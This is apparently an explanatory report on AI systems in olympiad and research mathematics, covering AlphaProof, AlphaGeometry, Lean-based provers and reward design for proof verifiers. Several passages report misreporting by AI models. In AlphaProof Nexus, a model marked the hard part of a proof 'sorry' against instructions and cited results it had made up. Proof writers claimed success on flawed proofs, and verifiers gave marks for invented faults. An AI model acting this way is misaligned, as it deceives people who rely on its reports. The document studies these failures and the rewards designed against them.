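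Trying the columns one by one works within 2,023 attempts. The answer is three, though one reader of the Lemmata post had been convinced that it was around 12. On the first attempt Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. If the monster is not at the edge of the grid, he can pass it on the left or the right, step down to the third row, move sideways until he is directly below it, and then walk straight down. The rest of that column is safe, because its only monster is above him. The third row also has only one monster, and it cannot block both routes, so one of the next two attempts must succeed. If the first monster is at the edge, a staircase-shaped path works similarly. Two attempts are not enough, because Turbo might meet a monster as soon as he enters the second row and another as soon as he enters the third.

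A child can follow the solution once someone has explained it. The problem needs almost no background knowledge and little depth, but the solver has to understand an unfamiliar situation from scratch. There is no formula to apply repeatedly, so AlphaProof's approach to P6 was of little use. According to Epoch AI, combinatorics problems are often like this, with more original set-ups than problems in other fields and less use for what a contestant has learned.

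Formal languages add a further difficulty. People understand the idea of a strategy intuitively, but stating P5 in Lean requires defining it as a rule that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns his next path. Lemmata reports that the Google DeepMind team took more than a day just to write down the problem.

Language models that work in ordinary prose avoid that obstacle, but they did no better. o4-mini-high failed to solve the problem in any of Epoch AI's 100 runs. In the Lemmata experiments, the same model listed 300 likely answers, none of them correct, and models could not find a strategy even when told the answer. A person would solve the problem by sketching paths on a grid, and models had often been weak at spatial reasoning.

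Epoch AI counted at least one hard combinatorics problem in eight of the previous ten olympiads, and two as hard as P5 in three of them. A system can miss one problem and still win gold, so even a system that couldn't solve any hard combinatorics problems could have won the medal in most years.

### What the argument predicted and what happened

Two predictions follow from the argument. If applying procedures and writing proofs are separate abilities, models trained on final answers should remain poor at proofs. If training cannot supply ideas, systems should keep failing on hard combinatorics problems, where standard methods help least.

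| Prediction | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at final answers does not carry over to proofs | Not tested: AlphaProof trained on formal proofs | Looked right in spring, wrong by July | Wrong |
| Systems fail on hard combinatorics | Right: P3 and P5 unsolved | Right: P6 unsolved | No unsolved problems in the perfect scores |

Early in 2025, the prediction about proofs looked correct. Models that did well on the AIME could solve only the two easiest problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. In July, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each wrote complete proofs for five IMO problems. Their developers had worked on proof-writing, so these results alone don't show that skill at finding answers carried over to writing proofs.

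Better evidence comes from a model that was already public. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that the model, with no further training, also solved five of the six problems when it was prompted carefully and made to check its own proofs. Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had independently verified the result. If the result holds, a general-purpose model already had most of the ability it needed and was failing mainly because it did not catch its own mistakes.

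However, a commenter under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a LessWrong discussion of that summer's result, observed that language models still did not reliably understand what a proof is or when a problem calls for one. The sceptics were right that models good at finding answers do not automatically become good at writing proofs, but they overestimated how much work it would take to teach them.

The prediction about combinatorics held up longer. Under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem of 2024 was P3, because it was combinatorics and P6 was algebra, so AlphaProof's most famous success, on P6, did not count as solving the hardest problem. The hardest problem of 2025 under the rule was P6, another combinatorics problem, which Google's and OpenAI's models both failed to solve. Its answer is much lower than the obvious guess of 4,048, and according to Epoch AI no language model found it.

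The models did solve an easy combinatorics problem that year, P1 (given in full in nor-blog, 2025). Contestants had to cover a triangular array of points with n lines and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. A person looking at the picture can see that once n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves the same problem, one size smaller. A reference solution makes this reduction in a sentence, whereas Google's and OpenAI's models each needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suggested that the models were making up for a lack of spatial intuition with extra thinking time.

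Failure on P6 of 2025 is weaker evidence for a difference in kind than failure on the snail problem. P6 was extremely hard, so a system that was merely not good enough yet would have failed it too.

In 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks under the IMO's own grading. The two hard problems, P3 and P6, were still hard for people. On each, five of the six British contestants scored 0 or 1, according to results published by the British Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 contestants worldwide had perfect papers, according to The Straits Times. The AI scores refute the broad claim that machines would stall on the hardest problems. They count against the narrower claim only to the extent that the paper included hard combinatorics, and a score of 42 does not show whether a system found elegant ideas or reached its solutions laboriously.

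### The line moves to research

By the time of the 2025 golds, several mathematicians thought the more important difference was between olympiad problems and research, not between school mathematics and olympiad problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called an AI tool that wins gold "obviously immensely impressive" but denied that this meant a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, he wrote, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed several probable obstacles to autonomous research, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that some of them might be overcome soon, or might already have been.

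Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University quoted him in her Scientific American article and added an example from her own field, category theory. Every AI model she had asked made the same subtle error of assuming that a fact about ordinary categories also holds for a more general kind.

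Buzzard's comparison applies only partly to language models. An eighteen-year-old medallist cannot help researchers largely because he hasn't yet read what they have read, and a language model has read much of it. One commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argued that research problems in some areas are easier than the harder olympiad problems, because someone who knows enough earlier results can get far by combining them in fairly straightforward ways. Litt's obstacles are more serious for machines, since wide reading doesn't remove them.

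Results from 2026 also challenge this boundary. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI systems' answers for First Proof, a project that tests such systems on research-level problems. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that four systems together received passing grades on seven of the ten problems, though any one system may not have solved all seven.

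In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000, and it released versions of the proofs in Lean. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Solving ten problems out of twelve would suggest much greater ability than solving ten out of a thousand.

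These results undercut the South Korean contestant's distinction between olympiad and research problems, because nobody could have guaranteed in advance that those ten problems had reachable solutions. They are a weaker test of Litt's list. People chose the problems and stated them precisely, so the system did not have to decide which questions were worth months of work. A theorem with a Lean check also provides about as clear a reward as mathematics offers.

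OpenAI made its largest claim in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, reports that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. A Lean check guards against false steps but does not establish how much of the work was the machine's own. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his dealings with OpenAI and his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The blogger was still trying to work out what had happened.

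## Training experiments with formal proofs

Formal proof suited reinforcement learning because it leaves little room for reward hacking. A fluent argument may hide a gap from a verifier that grades prose, but Lean checks only whether each step is valid.

### A two-line theorem

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) introduces Lean with a proof that if a equals b, then b equals a:

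```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers, a and b, and gives the name h to the assumption that a = b. The claim, b = a, follows the brackets, and the word "by" opens the proof. Lean now holds a proof state, which lists what is available (a, b and h) and what remains to be proved (b = a). The second line is a tactic, an instruction that changes the proof state. It reverses h and submits the result, b = a, which matches the goal, so nothing remains to be proved. Lean then expands the tactic into a complete logical derivation, and its core program, the kernel, checks it.

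Few mathematicians would notice the difference between a = b and b = a, but if the second line were "exact h", Lean would report an error, because h states that a = b and the goal is b = a.

Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets people build a long proof in stages by closing a goal without proving it. A finished proof contains none. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rule matters. It describes failures in AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes Lean. The model often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper statement, a slightly reworded version of the original problem, and marked it "sorry". It kept doing so even when instructed not to. In other attempts it used "sorry" for statements that it described as established results, but which the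 researchers found it had made up. A human grader might accept a confident reference to the literature, but Lean counts the proof as unfinished.

The simplest way to use Lean in training is to reward the model when Lean accepts its proof, as *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did. The drawback is that this reward is all or nothing, so a proof that fails at the last step gets the same reward as gibberish.

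### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof solved three of the four problems that earned Google DeepMind a silver-level score in 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

The team first needed to find enough problems, because people have written very little mathematics in formal languages. It trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate problem statements, without solutions, into Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the team started with about a million problems in ordinary language. A press release from Nature Asia gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, which would be about 80 for each original problem.

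Many of the translations were wrong, but as Lemmata points out, this hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a problem stated in Lean. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it could learn something even from one that mistranslation had made false. Inaccurate machine translation was enough to overcome the obstacle Szegedy had raised, at least for practice problems.

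The second part is a language model that suggests tactics. It first trained on Lean's main library, where it learned common tactics, and then on the translated problems with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Proving a theorem becomes a game in which a position is an unfinished proof, a move is a tactic, and AlphaProof wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. A tree search looks several moves ahead, mostly along the branches that the model rates as promising.

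In a proof, unlike in a board game, one move can create several positions, all of which have to be won. A proof by induction, for example, requires proving both the starting case and the step from each number to the next. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the team member Julian Schrittwieser, explains that when a move splits the proof in this way, the search gives it the score of its hardest part. This makes sense because the starting case is often trivial, and proving it is little evidence that the whole proof will succeed.

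The third part is the training loop, in which the team trained the model on proofs and disproofs that the search found and Lean accepted. The model then made better suggestions in the next search. This went on for weeks before the 2024 contest, over millions of problems. The loop is also a partial answer to the sceptics' claim that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model never succeeds. A pool of that size contains easy problems as well as hard ones, and search can find proofs that the model would not have written in a single attempt. Training on each success helps the model solve slightly harder problems.

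AlphaProof still struggled with the hardest past contest problems after this training, according to *DeepMind's latest*, an Ars Technica article. The team therefore added a fourth part, which it called test-time reinforcement learning. Given a hard problem, AlphaProof generated variations, tried to prove them, and trained on whatever it proved until it could solve the original. P2 of 2024 concerns pairs of numbers a and b, so one natural variation would be to fix b at 1. According to Lemmata, the changes to the model applied only to the problem at hand, and Thomas Hubert, who co-led the project, suggested in a talk that this step was crucial.

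AlphaProof was also slow, and more time did not always help. The team gave it an extra day on P3, hoping for an intermediate result worth one point, but it did not find one.

Lean can check a proof only of a definite statement, but four of the six problems in 2024 asked contestants to find an answer first. For these, the team had the public model Gemini 1.5 Pro write hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper, quoted in a thread that Wieser (2025) opened, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the candidates included the right answer to all four problems. One of the four was P5, the snail problem. Its right answer was on the list, which Lemmata had wondered about, but AlphaProof could not prove it.

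### What the special training was worth by 2026

Later work at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how much AlphaProof's training adds to a good language model. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a Lean proof with gaps and can send the gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. On one problem from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, AlphaProof filled every gap but one. Gemini classed that gap as too large and divided it into smaller lemmas (intermediate results), all of which AlphaProof then proved.

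Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 open problems by Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. They then tried a much simpler system on the same nine, with Gemini writing Lean and reading the error messages, and without AlphaProof. It also solved all nine, though the harder ones cost more.

The team concluded that the field is moving from specially trained provers towards simple loops around general models. Their evidence supports this for the nine problems but provides less support for the other 344, because the researchers ran the simple system only on problems that the full one had already solved. Special training was not necessary for any of the hardest proofs, though it did reduce their cost.

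### AlphaGeometry: a search for the missing point

Geometry needed its own system because there were very few geometry proofs in ordinary formal languages to train on. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which combines two programs. A symbolic engine starts from the given facts and applies fixed rules until it reaches the goal or can deduce nothing more. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model suggests an auxiliary construction, an extra point not mentioned in the problem, and the engine tries again.

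Suppose triangle ABC has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine's rules cannot reach the goal on their own, so the model adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. Then BD = DC, and triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. On Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad, the second version of the system added a point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is a right angle. This created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed, and the system finished 19 seconds after it received the translated problem.

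Trinh and colleagues used the engine to produce the training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine deduce everything it could from each. For each conclusion, they traced the proof backwards to find which points it used. When a proof used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion, they moved those points from the problem into the solution, as examples of useful constructions. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which involved a construction. None of their test problems was among these theorems.

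The model learned by predicting the next fragment of these proofs, so this was not reinforcement learning. As with AlphaProof, though, a program rather than a person guaranteed that the training material was correct.

The test set contained 30 geometry problems from the IMO since 2000 that AlphaGeometry's language could express. Trinh and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one part or another:

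| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Wu's method, an older algebraic technique | 10 |
| Engine with algebraic rules added | 14 |
| The same engine, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same engine, with constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
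| AlphaGeometry without extra training on constructions | 23 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone accounts for more than half of the score. Adding the trained model solves 11 more problems, while adding GPT-4 solves only one more, which suggests that learning where to put the extra point mattered most. The full system still solved 21 problems when trained on a fifth of the data, or when limited to less than 2 per cent of the search.

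Later experiments cast doubt on the importance of AlphaGeometry's language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding extra points at random solved 25 of the same 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. Simple rules for choosing the points raised the total to 28, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs by hand. The two projects used different engines and different amounts of search, so this does not prove that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance. But a fast engine with many guesses can clearly solve most of these problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) also reports roughly silver-level results on this set, using a combination of older algebraic and deductive methods with no language model.

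These results support the Romanian juror's claim about IMO geometry, although it took faster engines and more search to bear him out.

Learning did help with the last few problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) presents TongGeometry, which solved all 30 problems. It uses a model to estimate how promising each position is, and its designers say this model was instrumental in solving the two hardest problems, P6 of 2000 and P6 of 2008.

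### AlphaGeometry 2

The set of 30 left out the problems that the first AlphaGeometry could not express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, written as 50 separate problems. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. The average gold medallist would have scored the equivalent of 40.9.

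Part of the gain came from a more expressive language. The first version could not describe moving points or equations between several angles and covered 66 per cent of the problems, while the second covered 88 per cent. A new engine also made much more search possible by solving a set of 25 problems in about 3.4 seconds, down from nearly 20 minutes. The training set grew to around 300 million theorems, half of which needed a construction, compared with 9 per cent before.

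Yet the new engine alone solved only 16 of the 50, two more than the old one. The other 26 solutions needed constructions, which took a lot of guessing to find. When the model gave only its most likely suggestion, it solved 2 of 26 such problems. With 32 varied suggestions it solved 9. The full system ran several searches at once, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide. If an attempt failed, the system saved any facts the engine had proved about the original problem in a database that the other searches could use. The new system solved 38 of the 50 when it used the first version's set-up instead of these searches.

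Six of the eight failures involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language still could not express. The other two, P6 of 2018 and P6 of 2023, require advanced techniques that the engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might help with such cases, so they had reached gold-medallist level in geometry without yet using this method, which was at the centre of the forecasting dispute.

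### Seed-Prover, Aristotle and AxiomProver

AlphaProof chose one tactic at a time and consulted Lean after each. Other provers wrote a complete proof and consulted Lean once at the end. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, argues that the first approach consults Lean too often and the second too rarely.

ByteDance's alternative was to split proofs into lemmas. *Seed-Prover* (2025), the report on the first version, illustrates this with a proof that 1 + 2 = 3, divided into the lemmas 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 and a final line that combines them. On a hard problem, Lean can check each lemma separately, so the system can track how much of the problem remains. It can also combine lemmas from different attempts, so an attempt that fails overall may still contribute useful lemmas.

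The second version added a model that turns an ordinary-language proof into a Lean outline with gaps for another model to fill. ByteDance trained the outlining model with rewards based on a rubric of criteria for a good outline. Using a rubric brought back some of the judgement that formal proof was supposed to avoid, but only in planning, because Lean still had to accept the finished proof.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes the system from the American start-up Harmonic that reached gold level on the 2025 problems. The system is built around a tree search much like AlphaProof's. The search takes Lean code and tries to replace every "sorry" with a proof, using one model both to suggest tactics and to estimate how promising each position is. The important change from AlphaProof is that the model can also use a proof in ordinary language during the search. A separate reasoning process supplies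 these proofs, so the search does not have to find the main idea one tactic at a time.

Aristotle has had more trouble with research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026), written by the developers of a rival system, reports its attempts to formalise results from two of them. On the first, Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours and wrote 751 lines, but left two gaps at the deepest points of the argument. On the second, it ran for more than 24 hours and wrote 24 lines, leaving the file's only theorem unproved. LeanMarathon completed both. A competitor's test on two papers is thin evidence about which system is better, but the gaps are not in dispute, because Lean marks each of them.

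AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, is a set of cooperating agents. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), it takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and then looks for a proof, whereas AlphaProof relied on humans for the translation.

AxiomProver's best-documented test is the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates with 12 proof problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that it solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it took 110 minutes and generated 7 million tokens, or fragments of text, to produce a 652-line proof for the first problem. It had no special engine for geometry but solved a problem about circumcentres. The company took this as a sign that a prover can do without such an engine, in a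 passage quoted in Zhao's *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (2026).

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the openly available Numina-Lean-Agent, like AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. PutnamBench, a collection of 672 older Putnam problems stated in Lean, shows the speed of the change more clearly. When Lemmata looked at it before the 2025 olympiad, the best system had solved 1.5 per cent. By January 2026 the leader, Aleph Prover, had solved 668, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Seed-Prover had solved 329 and its successor 581, although the successor used ten days of GPU time per problem.

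Results on old problems may be inflated, because solutions can leak into training data. Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team said that the team published its Putnam proofs only as PDFs for this reason. Systems that took the 2025 exam when it was held could not have trained on its solutions, and their scores suggest that most of the improvement was real.

### Where the formal route falls short

Translation errors are harmless in training, but in a contest a correct proof of the wrong statement earns no points. Google DeepMind's staff therefore translated the 2024 contest problems by hand. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate 44 geometry problems into AlphaGeometry's much simpler language. Gemini wrote five versions of each and merged them, but succeeded on only 33.

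Lean cannot detect this kind of error. Two of the Erdős problems used "density" loosely, and AlphaProof Nexus proved a reading of each that the experts decided was not the intended one. The experts corrected the statements, and the system solved those as well. It also solved a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about number sequences and required the prover to confirm the first few terms of each sequence before attempting the conjecture. This caught some mistakes with little effort, but people still reviewed the 44 successes.

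Formal proofs can also be long in places where a person would write one line. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) presents a new theorem that AxiomProver proved in about 3,500 lines, of which more than 1,000 establish a single classical result that a mathematician would cite. According to the paper, turning the code into readable mathematics took far more than reformatting. Proofs can also stop working when Lean changes. One reader copied a proof from the AlphaProof paper and got an error because a tactic had since been rewritten. He needed the older version of Lean to check the proof.

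AlphaProof failed to solve two combinatorics problems in 2024, and combinatorics was still a weakness for formal provers at the 2025 Putnam. Axiom listed a combinatorial construction, along with two calculus problems, among those that are easy for people but were laborious for AxiomProver. The prover still solved it, and several of the nine Erdős problems solved in 2026 are in combinatorics, including one about the growth of the numbers in van der Waerden's theorem on colourings. The difficulty of stating such problems in Lean slowed these systems down but did not permanently limit what they could prove.

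## Training experiments with natural-language proofs

Lean can check formal proofs exactly, but it cannot check proofs written in ordinary prose. Developers at first got around this by rewarding models only for correct final answers, but by 2025 they were also training language models to judge whole proofs.

### A right answer from a wrong argument

Crossing out the two 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be correct. A program that checks only the answer gives this attempt the full reward, and reinforcement learning then makes the same bad step more likely.

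Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out two further problems with answer-based rewards. Many olympiad problems ask for a proof of a given statement, so there is no final answer to check. Models trained with these rewards are also poor at judging proofs, and often accept ones with obvious logical flaws.

Models can score much higher on final answers than on proofs. P1-30B-A3B, an open model trained on physics olympiad problems, got 69 per cent on AnswerBench, which checks only final answers. On IMO-ProofBench, where graders mark the whole argument, it got 34 per cent on the basic half and 6 per cent on the advanced half. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size, got 78 per cent on AnswerBench and 7 per cent on the advanced proofs. The tests use different problems, so difficulty may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

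### Why middling problems teach the most

DeepSeek-R1's training compared each attempt with the others at the same problem and divided the difference by the standard deviation. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, which describes an open model called SU-01, leaves out the division:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of all attempts at the same problem

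If four out of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, even for an attempt that was a single line away from a solution.

In general, if a share p of the attempts succeeds, the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.375 in the example above, and about 0.12 when one attempt in 16 succeeds. The model therefore has the most to learn from problems of medium difficulty.

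Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to do what it never does. For example, if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a success, so the model learns nothing from more than 98 per cent of the groups sampled for that problem.

Developers mostly deal with this by choosing training problems of suitable difficulty. NVIDIA kept problems that the starting model had solved in one, two or three of four tries. This filter keeps about 88 per cent of problems that the model solves half the time, 34 per cent of those it solves a tenth of the time, and 4 per cent of those it solves a hundredth of the time. SU-01's developers also removed problems that were too easy or too hard. During training, both teams skipped groups of attempts that had all earned the same reward.

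Filtering saves computation, but it also removes most of the problems at the edge of the model's ability. SU-01's developers tried to make more use of these problems. When exactly one of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, they stored that attempt and mixed it into later training until the model could solve the problem in half of its attempts. They did this only after they had begun to reward proofs, because a lone success under answer-based rewards is too likely to be a lucky guess.

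### DeepSeekMath-V2: a model that marks proofs

DeepSeek trained a verifier and used its marks as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The team collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and had an existing language model write and revise proofs for them. Mathematicians marked a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

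The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a mark. It has no reference solution. As long as it followed the required format, its reward in training was:

1 − |verifier's mark − mathematician's mark|

If it gave 0.5 to a proof that a mathematician had marked 0, for example, it earned 0.5.

With this reward, a verifier can give a flawed proof the right mark for an invented reason and still earn the full reward, although its criticism would be useless to anyone trying to repair the proof. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians score the criticisms too, and used those scores to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the mark. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right mark based entirely on invented faults earned little or nothing.

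The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also produced both quality scores, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier adapting to that particular model.

The proof-writing model had a related weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even if the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek's solution was to reward the self-assessment too:

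reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned mark × quality of the self-criticism

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's mark for its own proof and the verifier's mark. The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming the self-criticism gets the highest score for quality.

| Proof | Verifier's mark | Self-assigned mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
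| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps, denied | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, denied | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

In practice, a model that denies a fault should also score lower on the quality of its self-criticism, so the third figure is a maximum.

If half marks are ignored, a model whose proof is correct with probability p earns an average reward of p by claiming full marks and 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) by admitting failure. The two are equal when p is one half, so claiming full marks gives the higher reward only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. Repairing a wrong proof before submitting it, instead of admitting that it is wrong, raises the reward from 0.24 to 1.

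As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs fresh examples of them. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then used it as the starting point for the proof writer. They combined both skills in one model, which became the verifier at the start of the next round.

Marking the new proofs by hand was slow, so the team automated it:

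1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications check it, and the analysis counts only if most of them agree.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark hold up, the proof gets that mark. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1.
4. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

This procedure replaced human marking altogether in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' marks.

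The cycle is closer to self-play in Go than answer-based training is, because the verifier improves along with the proof generator. But if the verifier and the meta-verifier consistently miss the same kind of error, it can survive every round, and sampling them more will not expose it.

With extensive search, the finished model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs for DeepSeek, not for the IMO, and the model appeared four months after the 2025 contest.

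DeepSeek also found that its model wrote better proofs in a single attempt than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at about the level of a Chinese national school competition. This is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek marked the proofs with its own verifier, and the model had learned to write proofs that this verifier would accept.

### SU-01: answers first, then proofs

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and four universities published SU-01 in 2026. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. Its training started from P1-30B-A3B, the model that was much better at answers than at proofs.

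The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, wrote about 338,000 of them. Some were solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. In others, the stronger model checked a mathematical solution for faults or repaired a faulty one.

The order of the training examples mattered. In a trial with different data, the model scored 56 per cent on AnswerBench when it trained on the least familiar examples first, 40 per cent when the order was random, and 24 per cent when it trained on the most familiar first.

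Training continued with 200 steps of reinforcement learning. For the first 96, the reward depended on final answers to problems from a pool of 8,967. For the other 104, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored each complete mathematics solution 1 or 0. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 200,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| After this stage | AnswerBench | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
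|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| Supervised examples | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where rewards for final answers raised the score on basic proofs by 19 points, although that stage didn't include any grading of proofs. This goes against the sceptics' claim that skill at finding answers is no indication of skill at writing proofs. The starting model shows that the first skill doesn't guarantee the second, but practice at finding answers helped a lot once the model had been shown careful proofs.

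Training on proofs then made almost no difference except on the advanced problems, where the score rose by 13 points. It is hard to say how much of that rise came from the new reward, because in the same stage the developers also began to reuse rare successes and to give the model its own failed proofs to repair. The 104 extra training steps might also have helped under any reward.

To help protect the judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, against reward hacking, a filter also checked each solution before the model graded it. The filter replaced any text that contained stray formatting codes or severe repetition with a fixed fallback answer.

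### NVIDIA's two specialists

Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA started from a much larger model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained two specialists separately from the same general release, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning, whereas SU-01 went through its training stages in sequence.

The supervised specialist was trained on 414,890 examples covering 15,818 problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the proofs and revised unsuccessful ones up to three times. First attempts at a proof make up 14 per cent of the examples, and revisions make up 16 per cent. The other 70 per cent are examples of judging proofs, in which a model marks a proof or checks whether a mark is reliable.

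NVIDIA trained its reinforcement learning specialist on the 9,597 problems that had passed its filter. It largely followed DeepSeek's reward design but left out the self-assessment, so the reward depended only on the proof's mark. The model still improved quickly on a separate set of 133 proof problems, as judged by GPT-5.5. Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes may be useful, but it does not seem necessary for learning to write better proofs.

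SU-01 and NVIDIA's specialists both show that outsiders can train a model to write olympiad proofs, and both systems reached the gold-medal threshold with search. But the two results are not independent, because DeepSeek models wrote the supervised training examples for both projects. One also graded SU-01's proofs during training, and another graded the attempts that NVIDIA used to decide which problems to keep.

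The two projects may also share a weakness. One of 25 proofs that NVIDIA's search had accepted on its development problems relied on an invalid argument about swapping columns. All three of NVIDIA's models gave it full marks every time, while an outside panel of models gave it 0. SU-01's failed solution to P6 of 2025 relied on the same kind of invalid argument. Two proofs are weak evidence, but both projects could have picked up the mistake from their shared teacher.

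### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclosed

The two companies that reached gold in 2025 revealed much less. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system in two paragraphs. The system explored several possible solutions in parallel and could combine them before answering. Google DeepMind trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and added general advice on IMO problems to its instructions.

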